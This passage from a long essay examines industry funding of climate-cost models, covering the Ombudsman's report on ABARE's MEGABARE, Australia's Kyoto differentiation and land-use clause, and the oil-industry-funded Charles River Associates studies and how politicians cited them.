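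Her third criticism concerned disclosure. *Global Climate Change*, ABARE's main report based on MEGABARE, was published in November 1995 and acknowledged only the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade as a financial contributor. ABARE argued that the other sponsors had paid for the model, not for the research done with it. The Ombudsman rejected this distinction because a model's assumptions affect its results, and she called the acknowledgment misleading. ABARE had also named an economist, Peter Dixon, as an external referee of the report. Dixon said that he and two colleagues had spent only three days on an editorial assessment, and the evidence favored his account.

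The Ombudsman did not find that sponsors had distorted the results. She wrote that she did not seek to question the professional integrity of the modeling, and she left the model's quality for other economists to judge. Because she did not examine the model, her report does not clear it. She was more critical in her press release, where she said ABARE had "compromised the credibility of this work" by shutting out community views and not accurately declaring its funding.

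Some evidence in the Ombudsman's report favors ABARE. The minutes of the first committee's five meetings deal largely with technical matters. Alan Powell, an economist who resigned as the second committee's independent adviser, objected to the use of a "semi-secret, proprietary model" to justify government policy, but thought it unlikely that sponsors had unreasonably influenced the published results. ABARE also argued that its sponsors had differing interests and could not have agreed on a single fossil-fuel view. The Ombudsman found this argument weak because companies that disagreed on much else could still share an interest in what emission cuts would cost them.

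### The archive papers

Drilled, a news outlet that investigates the fossil-fuel industry's role in climate policy, published an article in 2026 based on nearly 2,000 pages from ABARE's files in the National Archives of Australia. The documents show that ABARE was in contact with oil companies several years before the model existed.

ABARE regularly asked the users of its research what it should study. In November 1988 Bob Foster, a manager at BHP Petroleum, replied that it would be timely to study the greenhouse implications of Australia's growing demand for electricity. On 8 March 1990 Richard Clarke of Shell Australia suggested that ABARE consider how greenhouse policies at home and abroad might affect Australia's resource and energy sectors, including its exports of coal and gas.

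Drilled argues that ABARE adopted the industry's framing, in which climate change was mainly a threat to exports. The letters do not fully support that claim. ABARE had invited the suggestions, and by Drilled's account it did not immediately take up Foster's. ABARE studied mining and energy markets, so it would probably have asked about coal exports without Shell's help. Both companies also had gas to sell and may have hoped to gain from a move away from coal. Foster pointed out that electricity produced more than half of Australia's fossil-fuel carbon dioxide and suggested research on gas supplies, while Clarke proposed a comparison of coal and gas for power stations.

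Barry Jones's career connected ABARE and the industry more closely. Jones managed the bureau's petroleum economics section, and a few weeks after Clarke's letter he urged the bureau to do more work on greenhouse issues. In 1991 he co-wrote a paper that treated climate policy as a comparison of costs and benefits, emphasized how uncertain the benefits were, and concluded that attempts to replace fossil fuels needed careful scrutiny. ABARE cited it for years. Jones later became head of the oil and gas producers' association, where he helped coordinate a campaign by heavy emitters against signing and ratifying the Kyoto Protocol. The papers contain no sign that he was working for the industry while at ABARE, but he brought the association his inside knowledge of the bureau.

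The most damaging papers concern commissioned research. In 1995 the same association hired ABARE to measure the industry's economic benefits. Employees of the association, BHP Petroleum and Esso read drafts and proposed changes, many of which ABARE seems to have accepted. An ABARE manager wrote that the challenge was to give the industry "something they can use without getting drawn into bad economics".

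ABARE had also done a confidential study of farm emissions for the Meat Research Corporation, whose program manager warned in 1992 that the corporation was not in the business of research that would "shoot industry in the foot". ABARE reworked the study and published it in April 1994 without mentioning the corporation. The press release said cutting emissions could cost farmers 652 million dollars, and it appeared around the time the government began discussing a carbon tax.

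Clive Hamilton, who founded a rival research group, the Australia Institute, and fought ABARE over its modeling in the 1990s, told Drilled that the bureau had been "actively in cahoots with the big polluters". He said that the Ombudsman had "pulled every punch". Fisher denied that outsiders or individual staff had steered ABARE toward working on climate change. He said that the modeling grew out of its research on freeing world trade and was meant to inform the government of its options in the negotiations.

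Critics had long complained that ABARE estimated the cost of cutting emissions but not the cost of climate change. Fisher replied that he had wanted a model that covered both, but that neither government nor industry would pay for more than a prototype. If so, the funding system influenced the research without any sponsor having to ask for a particular result. ABARE could finish only the studies that someone would pay for, and its clients were interested in the cost of cuts.

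### Differentiation becomes the national position

Australia's main demand before Kyoto was "differentiation", which meant giving each developed country a target suited to its economy instead of requiring the same percentage cut from all of them. A uniform target can require more effort from some countries than from others. For example, if two countries must hold their emissions at the 1990 level, and emissions would otherwise have grown by 10 percent in the first and 40 percent in the second, the first must cut 9 percent from its expected emissions and the second 29 percent. Australia argued that it was in the second country's position because of its coal-fired power and energy-intensive exports.

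The argument predated ABARE's model. According to an earlier article by Drilled, the Business Council lobbied before the 1992 Rio conference for international agreements to take account of Australia's economic circumstances. The government then let business and conservation groups join its official delegations to environmental negotiations, which the council described to its members in 1993 as "a rare opportunity".

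ABARE quantified the argument and helped present it abroad. In early June 1996 its economists gave a paper on equity at a London workshop on differentiation. Fisher served on the Australian negotiating team from 1996 to 2001, and Alexander Downer, the foreign minister, said he relied on the bureau's modeling. When 131 economists accused ABARE of overestimating costs and underestimating benefits, Downer answered that he could find a group of economists to sign almost anything.

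The demand became official policy in June 1996, when John Howard's new conservative government adopted its negotiating position. According to *Background to the 1996 and 1997 Cabinet records* (Strangio 2019), an essay for the National Archives, the overall aim was to "safeguard our national trade and economic interests". Australia would seek differentiated targets and oppose legally binding ones.

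The second demand soon looked hopeless. At the Geneva conference in July 1996 the United States backed binding targets, and Robert Hill, the environment minister, told cabinet that other delegations saw Australia as isolated.

By mid-1997 ministers feared that the United States and the European Union would agree on a uniform target. Hill, Downer and the energy minister advised their colleagues to stay in the talks, so that if the negotiations went badly, Australia would appear to have been "pushed off the cliff" rather than to have walked away. Howard argued for differentiated targets in Washington and London. The Americans and Europeans did not reach a deal on a uniform target, and ministers gave the campaign part of the credit.

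Cabinet also wanted stronger measures at home, which it thought would give Australia more bargaining power. Officials prepared several packages and admitted that none would hold emissions at the 1990 level. The packages were meant to deflect criticism that Australia was not fully committed to reducing emissions.

The records that Strangio summarizes are good evidence of what ministers wanted and how they planned to get it, but they contain little about lobbying. The ministers wrote about trade and competitors as matters of national interest, and they might have written the same way whether companies had persuaded them or they had reached that view themselves.

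### What Australia won at Kyoto

Australia failed to prevent binding targets but won targets that differed by country. Its own target allowed emissions 8 percent above their 1990 level, while developed countries had to cut theirs by an average of 5 percent.

The second concession was less visible and probably worth more. The last sentence of Article 3.7 required any country whose land use and forestry were a net source of emissions in 1990 to add that year's emissions from land-use change to the baseline for its target. In practice this helped almost only Australia, where farmers had been clearing large areas of woodland for grazing, and critics named it the "Australia clause". Negotiators added it in the last hours of the conference, according to the Australia Institute's *Land-use change and Australia's Kyoto target* (1999).

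The clause mattered because clearing had already fallen steeply, from an officially estimated 675,000 hectares in 1990 to 331,000 in 1991. The institute thought clearing had fallen because grazing had become less profitable and the best land had already been cleared. Crikey's *Australian government keen to rewrite history on deforestation* (2009) agrees that government action was not the main cause.

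The institute's figures show how much counting land clearing in the 1990 baseline would let Australia's other emissions rise. In 1990 Australia emitted 416 million metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent from energy, industry, farming and waste, and another 103 million from clearing. The total was about 518 million, after rounding, so the limit of 108 percent was 560 million. If farmers went on clearing at the 1997 rate, clearing would produce only 54 million tons in 2010, leaving 506 million for everything else, 22 percent more than in 1990. If the government also met its stated goal of no net loss of vegetation, other emissions could rise by 33 percent.

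The clause had a reasonable justification. Another article of the protocol made countries count emissions from deforestation during 2008 to 2012 without including them in the general baseline. GRID-Arendal's *Land Use, Land-Use Change and Forestry*, an online copy of an IPCC report, presents the clause, Article 3.7, as a correction of this anomaly. Without it, Australia's limit would have been 108 percent of 416 million tons, or 449 million. Subtracting 54 million for clearing would have left 395 million for everything else, 5 percent less than the 416 million baseline. The clause therefore turned a modest cut in these other emissions into a large permitted increase without changing the published target.

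However, the correction could have been less generous. It used a year when clearing was exceptionally high and left out Australia's forests, which were absorbing carbon and would have lowered the baseline. The institute calculated that the target would have been 528 million tons instead of 560 million if the drop in clearing had come a year earlier. The 1990 estimate was also shaky, because the official inventory's figure for Queensland, where most of the clearing took place, was only interim.

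Hill received a standing ovation at the first cabinet meeting after Kyoto, according to Crikey. The institute's *Cheating our way towards Kyoto* later accused the government of knowing about the decline when it insisted on the clause. The government replied that it had already published the land-use figures. Both claims may be true, because other delegations could have had the figures without working out what they implied. The institute blames the government, not a company, for the clause, but coal and power companies benefited because the decline in clearing let their emissions grow.

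### The refusal of 2002

Australia had obtained an easy target and signed the Kyoto Protocol in April 1998, so the protocol's terms alone do not explain why it refused to ratify. The most important change was that the United States rejected the protocol in 2001.

Howard told parliament on 5 June 2002 that Australia would not ratify the protocol. He said ratification would help "dirty industries" move to developing countries and take Australian jobs with them (Scoop, *Australian Hansard*, 2002). According to the cabinet papers, ministers considered the matter in July, after Howard had made the decision public, and agreed not to ratify unless someone could show that it was in the national interest. They noted that the United States had left the process and that Australia risked "burdening its emissions-intensive trade-exposed industries with costs not faced by competitors".

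The New Daily's *Cabinet papers* (2023) quotes another line from the same decision, "the indications are the overall costs could be low". Ministers asked for more work on particular regions and industries. They had also been advised that, without new policies, emissions would reach about 111 percent of the 1990 level, which was close to the target. The eventual figure was 104 percent. The National Archives of Australia's *The 2002 Cabinet papers in context* also judges that the fall in land clearing had put the country in a strong position to comply.

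The government refused to ratify Kyoto even though 71 percent of Australians thought ratification would be in the country's interest, according to a survey that month reported in edie's *Keen on climate change solutions but no to Kyoto*. Their support posed little threat to the government in 2002, when it had just won an election fought largely over asylum seekers and terrorism.

### Emissions trading and the leaked minutes

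A 2003 decision on emissions trading concerned domestic policy rather than ratification, but it shows how the Howard government dealt with large emitters. That year ministers proposed a national emissions trading system, possibly starting in 2012, and advised that it would have little or no effect on the economy by 2010. Howard then met industry leaders, who objected to the government announcing even a preference for emissions trading. Cabinet dropped the plan on 8 September, according to AAP's *Howard's key role in quashing emissions trading scheme*. This is the clearest Australian case of companies affecting a decision, because cabinet abandoned a specific proposal from ministers after the companies objected. The order of events does not prove that the meeting was decisive, as Howard may already have disliked the plan.

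On 6 May 2004 Howard met an advisory group of fossil-fuel producers and large energy users to discuss a rule that required power companies to buy a set amount of renewable electricity. A government-commissioned review had recommended extending the rule. The acting chairman of Rio Tinto's Australian business took notes, which someone leaked.

Resilience's *Australia* (2004), a reprint of a *Sunday Age* report, describes the notes. Industry minister Ian Macfarlane told the group that investment in renewables was running ahead of plan. Howard said that extending the scheme would cost industry 1.7 billion dollars and that a fund for low-emission technology was more attractive. He added that the government could not credibly ignore the review and needed an alternative that would pass "the pub test". The companies agreed. Macfarlane asked for "absolute" confidentiality to avoid an outcry from the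 renewable energy industry.

The energy white paper that followed in June contained a $500 million technology fund and left the renewable target unchanged. Hamilton told the national broadcaster that Howard had asked the biggest polluters what to do. Macfarlane replied that he had also met regularly with renewable companies and made "no apologies for consulting with industry". Both statements are in Fowler (2004), in *Australia*.

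The minutes fit Hamilton's description only in part. They show that the companies had privileged and secret access, and in another set that Fowler obtained, an official says the government wanted to adjust policy to accommodate industry's direction. But at the May meeting Howard himself proposed the fund, and the companies endorsed it. The notes read more like a record of allies working out how to present a shared preference than of lobbyists changing a government's mind.

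Labor ratified the protocol in December 2007, within weeks of winning office. The official analysis of the treaty, in Parliament of Australia's *Documents tabled on 25 June 2008* (2008), describes ratification as a key election commitment. Howard later named climate change as one of the issues that had contributed to his defeat. The reversal shows that industry could not prevent ratification once its allies had lost office, but whether it counts against the producer-influence view depends on comparisons with other countries.

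### Would a coal exporter have wanted the same terms anyway?

The Conversation's *Cabinet papers 1992-93* describes Australia as a reluctant participant in climate talks under Paul Keating, Howard's Labor predecessor. That reluctance was visible at the time of the Rio conference, before ABARE started building its model, so the model cannot have caused it.

Howard's own explanation also doesn't depend on lobbying. When the archives released the 1996 and 1997 papers, he said that an aluminium smelter could go to Indonesia, Malaysia or China, where environmental rules were weaker. SBS's *Coalition hesitant to sign climate pact* reports this remark, which he made long after he had any need to please the smelters. Iceland won an even more lenient target than Australia without a coal industry to lobby for it. Fisher pointed out that a uniform target would have been ruinous for Iceland's aluminium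 smelters, although they ran on renewable power.

Coal made Australian governments cautious, but it did not determine how much they would offer. Australia had the same coal economy in 1990, when Bob Hawke's Labor government took a different position and adopted a conditional interim target of cutting emissions by 20 percent by 2005. The Conversation's *Cabinet papers 1990-91* reports that the environment department was isolated within the government. The department succeeded with the help of environmental groups and by pointing out that three state and territory governments had already accepted the target.

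For these reasons, companies probably did not invent the demand for differentiation, and Australia would probably have refused a uniform cut even without them. ABARE's sponsors probably made an existing preference easier to defend by helping to pay for estimates that critics could not fully check. It is hard to say how much difference their money made, because the Ombudsman did not test the model and other departments that wanted similar terms were also paying for it.

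The case for producer influence is stronger on the refusal to ratify. Ministers had advice that the overall cost of ratifying could be low, but they refused because it might harm a few export industries now that the United States had withdrawn. A government could have made that choice without any lobbying, since the jobs at risk were concentrated in particular towns while the treaty's benefits were spread widely. But the coal and aluminium producers the government was protecting were also among the businesses that had paid for seats on ABARE's committees.

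## Industry cost studies and how far they overstated the cost

Australian companies helped pay for a government model. In the United States, the American Petroleum Institute repeatedly commissioned its own cost studies, starting in 1991, from the consulting firm Charles River Associates (CRA). David Montgomery, who led the work, had earlier worked at the Congressional Budget Office and at the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency. Paul Bernstein and Thomas Rutherford joined him for the mid-1990s studies.

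The main history of this work is by Benjamin Franta, who interviewed Bernstein and has also served as a consulting expert in climate litigation. In *Weaponizing economics* (2021), Franta argues that CRA's models inflated the cost of climate policy, that the economists ignored its benefits, and that the industry often presented their results as independent. These charges need separate evidence, because an estimate can be sound even if its funding is undisclosed, and a company can use a sound estimate misleadingly. The evidence for hidden sponsorship and one-sided use is strong. Whether the estimates were too high is harder to judge, and the answer for 2010 differs from the answer for later decades.

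### From an emissions forecast to a loss of income

CRA never published all the details of its model, but Montgomery described the 1997 version in a chapter of *The Costs of Kyoto* (Montgomery, Fisher and Lal, 1997), and Franta has reconstructed the main steps from the public reports.

A high growth forecast makes any fixed emissions target look more expensive. The economists forecast that, without climate policy, carbon emissions in the rich countries of the OECD would grow from 2.8 billion metric tons in 1990 to 4.7 billion in 2030. The stricter of the two policies they tested required these countries to cut emissions to 10 percent below the 1990 level by 2010, or about 2.5 billion tons, and keep them there. That meant cutting forecast emissions by 30 percent in 2010 and 47 percent in 2030. For the United States, where they expected faster growth, the cut reached 52 percent in 2030.

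Next they worked out how expensive energy had to become before people would use that much less of it. Companies in the model combined labor, capital and energy. How easily they could replace one with another depended on the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. For example, if companies must use 30 percent less energy relative to labor and capital, the relative price of energy has to double with an illustrative elasticity of 0.5, or rise about fourfold with one of 0.25. Economists estimate elasticities from past behavior, which may be a poor guide to behavior decades later.

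The carbon price is the increase in fossil-fuel prices needed to meet a given target. Depending on the target, the projected price was $200 to $350 per ton of carbon in 2010 and $430 to $580 in 2030. American economists of the time usually gave prices per ton of carbon rather than per ton of carbon dioxide. Burning a ton of carbon produces 3.67 tons of carbon dioxide, so $200 per ton of carbon is about $55 per ton of carbon dioxide.

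The last step was the loss of income. Companies that pay more for energy produce less with the same workers and machines, and their exports cost more. Under the stricter policy, the OECD's gross domestic product (GDP) in 2030 was 2.8 percent below the forecast. Energy-exporting countries lost 2.3 percent because they sold less oil at lower prices, and other regions lost half a percent or less.

The 2.8 percent is a loss in the size of the economy in 2030, not a yearly reduction in its growth rate. With that loss, an economy growing by 2 percent a year reaches its forecast 2030 income about 17 months late.

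### What the economists fixed and what they left out

The model included a "backstop" fuel, a carbon-free energy source available in unlimited quantities. According to Franta, the economists permanently fixed its price at six times that of fossil fuel, or four times if clean energy turned out cheaper than expected. Once the carbon price had made fossil fuel as expensive as the backstop, users switched to the backstop and the carbon price stopped rising.

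The backstop lowered the cost estimates. Montgomery wrote that without it, France, Italy and Japan would have needed carbon taxes two to three times as high as the American and Canadian ones. But its fixed price ruled out the possibility that research and mass production would make clean energy cheap. In 1997, Florentin Krause, who directed a research project on sustainable energy, similarly objected that CRA had left out how companies would innovate in response to a cap.

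The assumption looks bad now that new wind and solar plants often produce electricity more cheaply than new coal or gas plants. In a Project Syndicate article, Franta cited it as a reason to consider the whole analysis flawed. But the assumption matters much less for Kyoto's target period of 2008 to 2012, when clean energy was still expensive, than for 2030. In Montgomery's results, the backstop did not become worth using in France, Italy or Japan until 2015.

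The fixed price is also hard to reconcile with Montgomery's earlier advice. In *The Cost of Controlling CO2 Emissions*, Montgomery (1992) argued for waiting, partly because it was "reasonable to assume better technology will significantly lower the cost" of cutting emissions. If cheaper technology was a good reason to wait until 2010, it should also have reduced the estimated cost for 2030.

Franta overstates one point when he writes that CRA assumed countries would cut emissions mainly by using less energy and not by replacing fossil fuels. Montgomery's chapter describes countries switching to more expensive fuels, and explains that France had fewer chances to do so because it already relied heavily on nuclear power.

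The larger omission was the damage that lower emissions would prevent. The 1991 study included only a very low estimate of this benefit, with none until about 2100 and never more than 0.5 percent of national income. The later models left it out entirely. Bernstein told Franta that the economists counted the reduction in emissions but "didn't quantify that in terms of dollars". They also assumed that the economy was already working as well as it could without a climate policy. Because the models counted no benefits and assumed there was no existing waste to remove, any limit on emissions would appear as a loss.

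Including the benefits might not have reversed the result. The Clinton White House's *The Kyoto Protocol and the President's Policies to Address Climate Change* (1998) cites the economist William Cline's estimate that doubling greenhouse gas concentrations would cost the United States about 1.1 percent of GDP a year. But Kyoto alone would have prevented only part of that damage. In Montgomery's results, world emissions in 2030 were still 28 percent above their 1990 level under the stricter policy, because developing countries' emissions kept growing. The Cato Institute's *The Costs of Reducing Carbon Emissions* argues on these grounds that even the cheapest version of the treaty cost too much. The White House saw the treaty as insurance against abrupt and possibly catastrophic climate changes, but did not put a dollar value on the benefits either.

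### CRA's results from 1991 to 1998

The American Petroleum Institute paid for all four of these studies, at least in part.

| Year | Limit on emissions | Price per ton of carbon | Loss of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | At or below current levels | $200 | 1.7% of US national income in 2020, 2.4% in 2100 |
| 1996 | 20% below 1990 by 2005 | – | 3.5% of GDP in developed countries |
| 1997 | At 1990 levels, or 10% below, from 2010 to 2030 | $200–350 in 2010, $430–580 in 2030 | 2.8% of OECD GDP in 2030 (10% cut) |
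| 1998 | US Kyoto target, 7% below 1990 | Over $170 without foreign permits | Over $100 billion a year in the US if trading is restricted |

Franta describes the 1991 figure of $200 as the price of a 20 percent cut, but Montgomery's article gives it as the price of stabilizing emissions. Crow (1991), in *Carbon Tax Concerns*, reported that an Energy Department study released at about the same time estimated $500 per ton of carbon for a 20 percent cut by 2000. The first Bush administration was thus publishing figures at least as discouraging as the oil industry's.

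The 1996 and 1997 studies differed greatly on how much developing countries would lose. In 1996 the economists told delegates at the Geneva climate conference that developing countries would lose half as much as developed ones. A year later they estimated that developing countries would lose, on average, a tenth as much. The 1996 study assumed a stricter emissions limit, which may explain some of the difference.

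For the 1998 study, Montgomery tried to reconstruct the White House's still-unpublished calculation and concluded that Kyoto could cost ten times what the administration claimed. *Kyoto's costs* (Crow, 1998) lists Montgomery's reasons, including that the administration was too optimistic about replacing coal with gas and about trade in emission permits. The disagreement over permits alone can account for most of the gap.

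### How permits change the answer

Suppose the United States has to cut its emissions by 0.55 billion tons of carbon a year, and the cost of avoiding each ton rises in a straight line from almost nothing for the first ton to $200 for the last. The average cost is then $100 a ton, and making the whole cut at home costs $55 billion a year.

If American companies can buy permits abroad for $25 per ton of carbon, they will make only the cuts at home that cost less than that, which are an eighth of the total, or about 0.07 billion tons. These cuts cost an average of $12.50 a ton, or $0.9 billion. Permits for the remaining 0.48 billion tons cost $12 billion. The total is about $13 billion, less than a quarter of the cost without permits, although the target, the technology and the economy are the same.

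The White House's low estimate worked in much the same way. It put the cost at $7 to $12 billion a year, with permits at $14 to $23 per ton of carbon, by assuming that American companies could buy permits widely, including from important developing countries. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the estimate in *Climate Change* (2004). It inferred from the White House's own figures that the cost would have been $54 to $60 billion without foreign permits, and it put the cost at $23 to $26 billion if only Annex I countries traded. In the straight-line example, permit prices of $14, $23 and $55 give costs of $7, $12 and $26 billion, so the permit price alone explains almost all the variation in the White House's results.

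Montgomery had good reason to attack this assumption. Other governments opposed unrestricted trading at the time, and developing countries had not agreed to limits that would let them sell permits as the White House imagined. The $7 billion estimate of Kyoto's cost depended on the United States winning most of its unresolved disputes over the rules.

A small difference in the growth forecast also affects the cost estimate. The White House assumed that the American economy would grow by 2.1 percent a year from 1995 to 2010, and the EIA assumed 2.3 percent. Over fifteen years, the higher rate makes the economy about 3 percent larger. If emissions grow in step, the required cut rises by about a tenth, because the target stays the same. In the straight-line example, the cost rises by about a fifth, because the extra tons are the most expensive to cut.

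The EIA's highest cost estimate for 2010 was $397 billion, or 4.2 percent of GDP. According to GAO, this was much higher than the White House's estimate partly because the EIA assumed faster growth and no foreign permits. The EIA also counted the temporary costs of adjustment, such as unemployment after a sudden rise in energy prices, while the White House's model assumed a smooth transition.

The second Bush administration, like oil companies and their consultants, used cost studies selectively. In 2002 the chairman of its Council on Environmental Quality told senators that Kyoto would have cost "up to $400 billion". He had picked the highest of the EIA's six scenarios, which started at $96 billion.

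### How CRA compared with other modelers

The best check on CRA's numbers is a government comparison, *Comparing Cost Estimates for the Kyoto Protocol* (Energy Information Administration, 1998). The agency asked several groups what it would cost the United States to keep emissions 7 percent below the 1990 level without buying permits abroad. The prices are in 1996 dollars per ton of carbon.

| Group | Price in 2010 | GDP loss in 2010 | Price in 2020 | GDP loss in 2020 |
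|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRA | $295 | 2.1% | $316 | 2.4% |
| WEFA, a forecasting firm | $265 | 3.2% | $360 | 2.0% |
| Electric Power Research Institute | $280 | 1.0% | $251 | 1.0% |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | $266 | 0.5–1.5% | $147 | 0.5–1.5% |
| Pacific Northwest National Laboratory | $221 | – | $286 | – |
| EIA | $348 | 4.2% | $305 | 0.8% |

CRA and WEFA received money from industry groups, including the American Petroleum Institute. Electric utilities funded the Electric Power Research Institute. The White House used the Pacific Northwest laboratory's model for its own low estimate of the cost.

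CRA's estimates for 2010 were not unusually high. Its carbon price was close to those of MIT and the utilities' institute and well below the EIA's. The EIA thought CRA's method probably underestimated the cost, because it grouped industries together and assumed investors could foresee the future. The GDP losses are harder to compare because the groups counted different amounts of adjustment cost. When the EIA left those costs out, the estimates for 2010 were closer together, at $60 to $94 billion, less than 1 percent of GDP.

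For 2020, however, CRA and WEFA had the two highest prices and the two largest losses of GDP. The EIA expected the economy to recover most of its lost output by then, while CRA expected the loss to grow. The main reason was their different assumptions about technology. WEFA assumed that a price of $360 per ton of carbon would raise the use of renewable energy in power generation by only 11 percent, whereas the EIA expected a 115 percent increase at a lower price. The Pacific Northwest laboratory's price also rose over time, so some modelers without industry money were pessimistic about technology too. But the industry-funded studies used more pessimistic assumptions, and their estimates for later decades were probably too high.

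Low estimates could also rest on doubtful assumptions. In 1997 five national laboratories concluded that the United States could return to 1990 emissions by 2010 at $50 per ton of carbon, with almost no loss of GDP. The EIA pointed out that they had assumed new cars would average 50 miles per gallon by 2010, that 73 percent of those cars would be diesels, and that households would buy energy-saving equipment that took 15 years to pay for itself. Consumers at the time wanted their money back within five years at most.

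The United States never carried out Kyoto, so no one can observe what it would have cost, but the emissions forecasts can be checked. The EIA expected American energy use to release 1.79 billion tons of carbon in 2010 without new policies, and it actually released about 1.5 billion. A deep recession and cheap natural gas account for much of the difference. Kyoto's target, applied to energy emissions alone, was about 1.25 billion tons, so the country would have needed roughly half the cut the EIA had expected. In the straight-line example, where the cost of cutting one more ton rises in proportion to the tons already cut, halving the cut reduces the total cost by three quarters. This was a large overestimate, but the government's forecasters made it too, so it is not evidence that the industry's money had biased anyone.

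### ABARE's cost per person

ABARE's estimates were open to a different criticism, about how the bureau presented them. Brian Fisher, its head, summarized them in another chapter of *The Costs of Kyoto*. ABARE used its MEGABARE model to test uniform cuts, in which every Annex I country returned to its 1990 emissions by 2010 and went 10 percent below them by 2020. In the model, the cuts left national expenditure in those countries 1.0 percent lower in 2020 than it would have been without them. ABARE expected their economies to grow by about 2 percent a year, so the loss equals about six months' growth.

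Fisher also gave the costs per person, in thousands of US dollars. These were the present value of all the losses from 2000 to 2020, not annual costs. ABARE added up twenty years of losses and gave less weight to later ones. If someone with an income of $20,000 loses 1 percent of it every year, the annual loss is $200, and the present value over twenty years is about $2,500 at a discount rate of 5 percent. Both numbers are correct, but a newspaper reader who sees only the larger one is likely to get the wrong impression.

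By this measure, the costs for Australia, Japan, New Zealand and Norway were many times those for other rich countries, a result that supported Australia's demand for differentiated targets. Fisher stated that his figures left out the cost of climate change. He also found that tradable permits would make the cuts cheaper for the world as a whole, although Australia would still lose coal exports.

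The estimates were relevant to the uniform targets Australia was trying to avoid, but they were a poor guide to the cost of ratifying the treaty, which gave Australia a much easier target.

American opponents of Kyoto used ABARE's results without these distinctions. In a June 1997 press release, *Climate Change Policy*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute cited ABARE's report as proof that binding limits would be "devastating to families". Fisher and Montgomery were by then regular speakers at the same events. According to Drilled, both presented their models at a 1996 symposium in Paris that Exxon and BP staff had organized, to an audience that included environment ministers.

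### From the sponsor to a senator's speech

The CRA figure whose later use is best documented came from the 1997 study, which disclosed on its title page that the American Petroleum Institute had paid for it.

Mobil, a member of the institute, then bought an advertisement in the *New York Times* to publicize the results. It put the expected loss of American GDP at $105 billion in 2010, rising to $460 billion in 2030. Mobil attributed these numbers to "a study just issued by Charles River Associates" and did not mention that the institute had funded the study or that the study left out the benefits.

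Chuck Hagel used the study in the Senate to argue for the Byrd-Hagel resolution. He called CRA "a leading economic modeling firm" and told senators it estimated that a cap at the 1990 level would "reduce economic growth by one percent a year", and by 3 percent later. He did not mention the sponsor either. Mobil's $105 billion was about 1.1 percent of the GDP that the EIA expected for 2010, so Mobil and Hagel were probably giving the same result in different units.

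Hagel may only have phrased the result badly, but his speech, taken literally, implied a cost several times larger than the one in the study. If growth were one percentage point lower every year for twenty years, the economy would end up about 18 percent smaller than it would otherwise have been. CRA projected a loss of about 3 percent in 2030.

The industry changed CRA's findings on other occasions too. In a 1992 letter to the *New York Times*, William O'Keefe of the American Petroleum Institute warned of a 2 percent drop in national income in the second half of the 1990s, but Montgomery had estimated a 1.7 percent drop for 2020. O'Keefe called CRA "an economics research organization" and did not mention that his institute had hired it.

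The Global Climate Coalition promoted the 1997 study with a press release, *Analysis Points to Economic Losses* (1997). According to ClimateFiles, the coalition emphasized that many developing countries would "suffer significant economic harm". Montgomery's chapter predicts losses of 1.0 percent of GDP for Mexico and 1.6 percent for Ecuador, which both export oil. But he put China's loss at only 0.05 percent and thought India, South Korea and a few others might gain.

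According to the EIA, CRA's model also lacked the detail needed to represent unemployment during the transition. Yet in 1998 Senator Mike Enzi cited CRA for a claim that the treaty would destroy 3.1 million jobs by 2010. That figure would have needed a further calculation with its own assumptions.

The *Oil & Gas Journal* reported the sponsorship in both 1991 and 1998, and in 1993 Montgomery appeared beside O'Keefe at a press conference on a proposed energy tax. When asked there whether his study was independent or designed to please the client, he replied that it was "certainly the first". But people outside the industry often heard a different description. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Clinton-Gore and the Costs of Kyoto* calls CRA and WEFA "highly respected private forecasters", and FreedomWorks' *The Real Cost of the Kyoto Protocol* calls them "independent economists". A member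 of Congress who relied on such material would not have learned from it that the oil industry had paid both firms.

The American Automobile Manufacturers Association commissioned another CRA study in 1997, which put the cost at $4,250 per household by 2030. The association and the American Petroleum Institute both backed that year's television campaign against Kyoto, according to a sponsor list preserved by the Climate Investigations Center.

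### The modelers' defense

Montgomery told Congress in 1997 that his estimates were, if anything, too low. CRA assumed that governments would use a carbon tax or tradable permits, which cut emissions where doing so is cheapest. But governments often prefer rules for particular products and exemptions for favored industries, which cost more per ton of emissions cut. This argument is reasonable, and the EIA agreed that several features of CRA's model led it to understate the treaty's cost.

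Montgomery also defended his type of model against engineering studies like the five laboratories' study. Such studies regularly find that people could save money by using less energy. He objected that they could not explain why people had not already done so.

The modelers could point to similar results from economists at universities. In the Oil & Gas Journal's *How climate change policy could shrink the federal budget surplus*, opponents of Kyoto said that professors at MIT and Stanford, like Montgomery, had found a heavy cost. Bernstein made the same point to Franta, who replied that fossil-fuel companies also fund MIT's climate program and Stanford's Energy Modeling Forum, where modelers compare their results. Drilled reports that the government and about 20 corporate affiliates, one of them Exxon, paid for the forum's comparison of Kyoto cost estimates. Industry money was common in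 the field, but it does not explain the EIA's results, which came from a government agency and were higher than CRA's for 2010.

Bernstein's view has changed more than Montgomery's, but less than some accounts suggest. In a September 2017 interview with Franta, Bernstein said he still believed the cost analyses were sound, but regretted that they covered only the costs and that he had not been able to tell "the whole story". Drilled dates the interview to 2022 and writes that Bernstein said the model was flawed.

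He thought that people should have used the models to rank policies. If a carbon tax and a set of efficiency standards reduce emissions by the same amount, they prevent the same climate damage, so a model that covers only costs can show which policy is better. Such a model cannot show whether acting is better than doing nothing, because it leaves out the damage that acting would prevent. The American Petroleum Institute used CRA's models for that comparison. Bernstein believed that the institute knew in advance that the models would show a cost, in which case it had no need to ask anyone to alter a result.

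### Later uses of the studies

CRA kept working for opponents of climate policy after the US had no prospect of ratifying Kyoto. The Global Climate Coalition commissioned a CRA study for the 2000 climate talks in The Hague. edie put the study's most striking result in its headline, *Cost of implementing Kyoto Protocol could exceed $1 trillion over twenty years*. One trillion dollars over that period averages $50 billion a year.

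In 2003 Senators John McCain and Joseph Lieberman proposed a national cap on emissions. Senator James Inhofe, who opposed the bill, quoted an estimate by Charles River Associates (CRA) that it would cost the average household up to $1,300 in 2010 and up to $2,300 by 2020. Charles River Associates (2003) had noted that MIT and the EIA put the cost at $100 to $500 a year. The estimates may not measure exactly the same thing, but this is better evidence that CRA's was inflated than anything in the 1998 comparison, because this time its figure was far above those of both a university and a government agency.

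Members of Congress cited the firm again in debates on emissions trading in 2005, 2008 and 2009. In 2009 Representative Virginia Foxx called it "the independent Charles River Associates International". In 2013 Inhofe told the Senate that nobody he knew of had ever challenged it.

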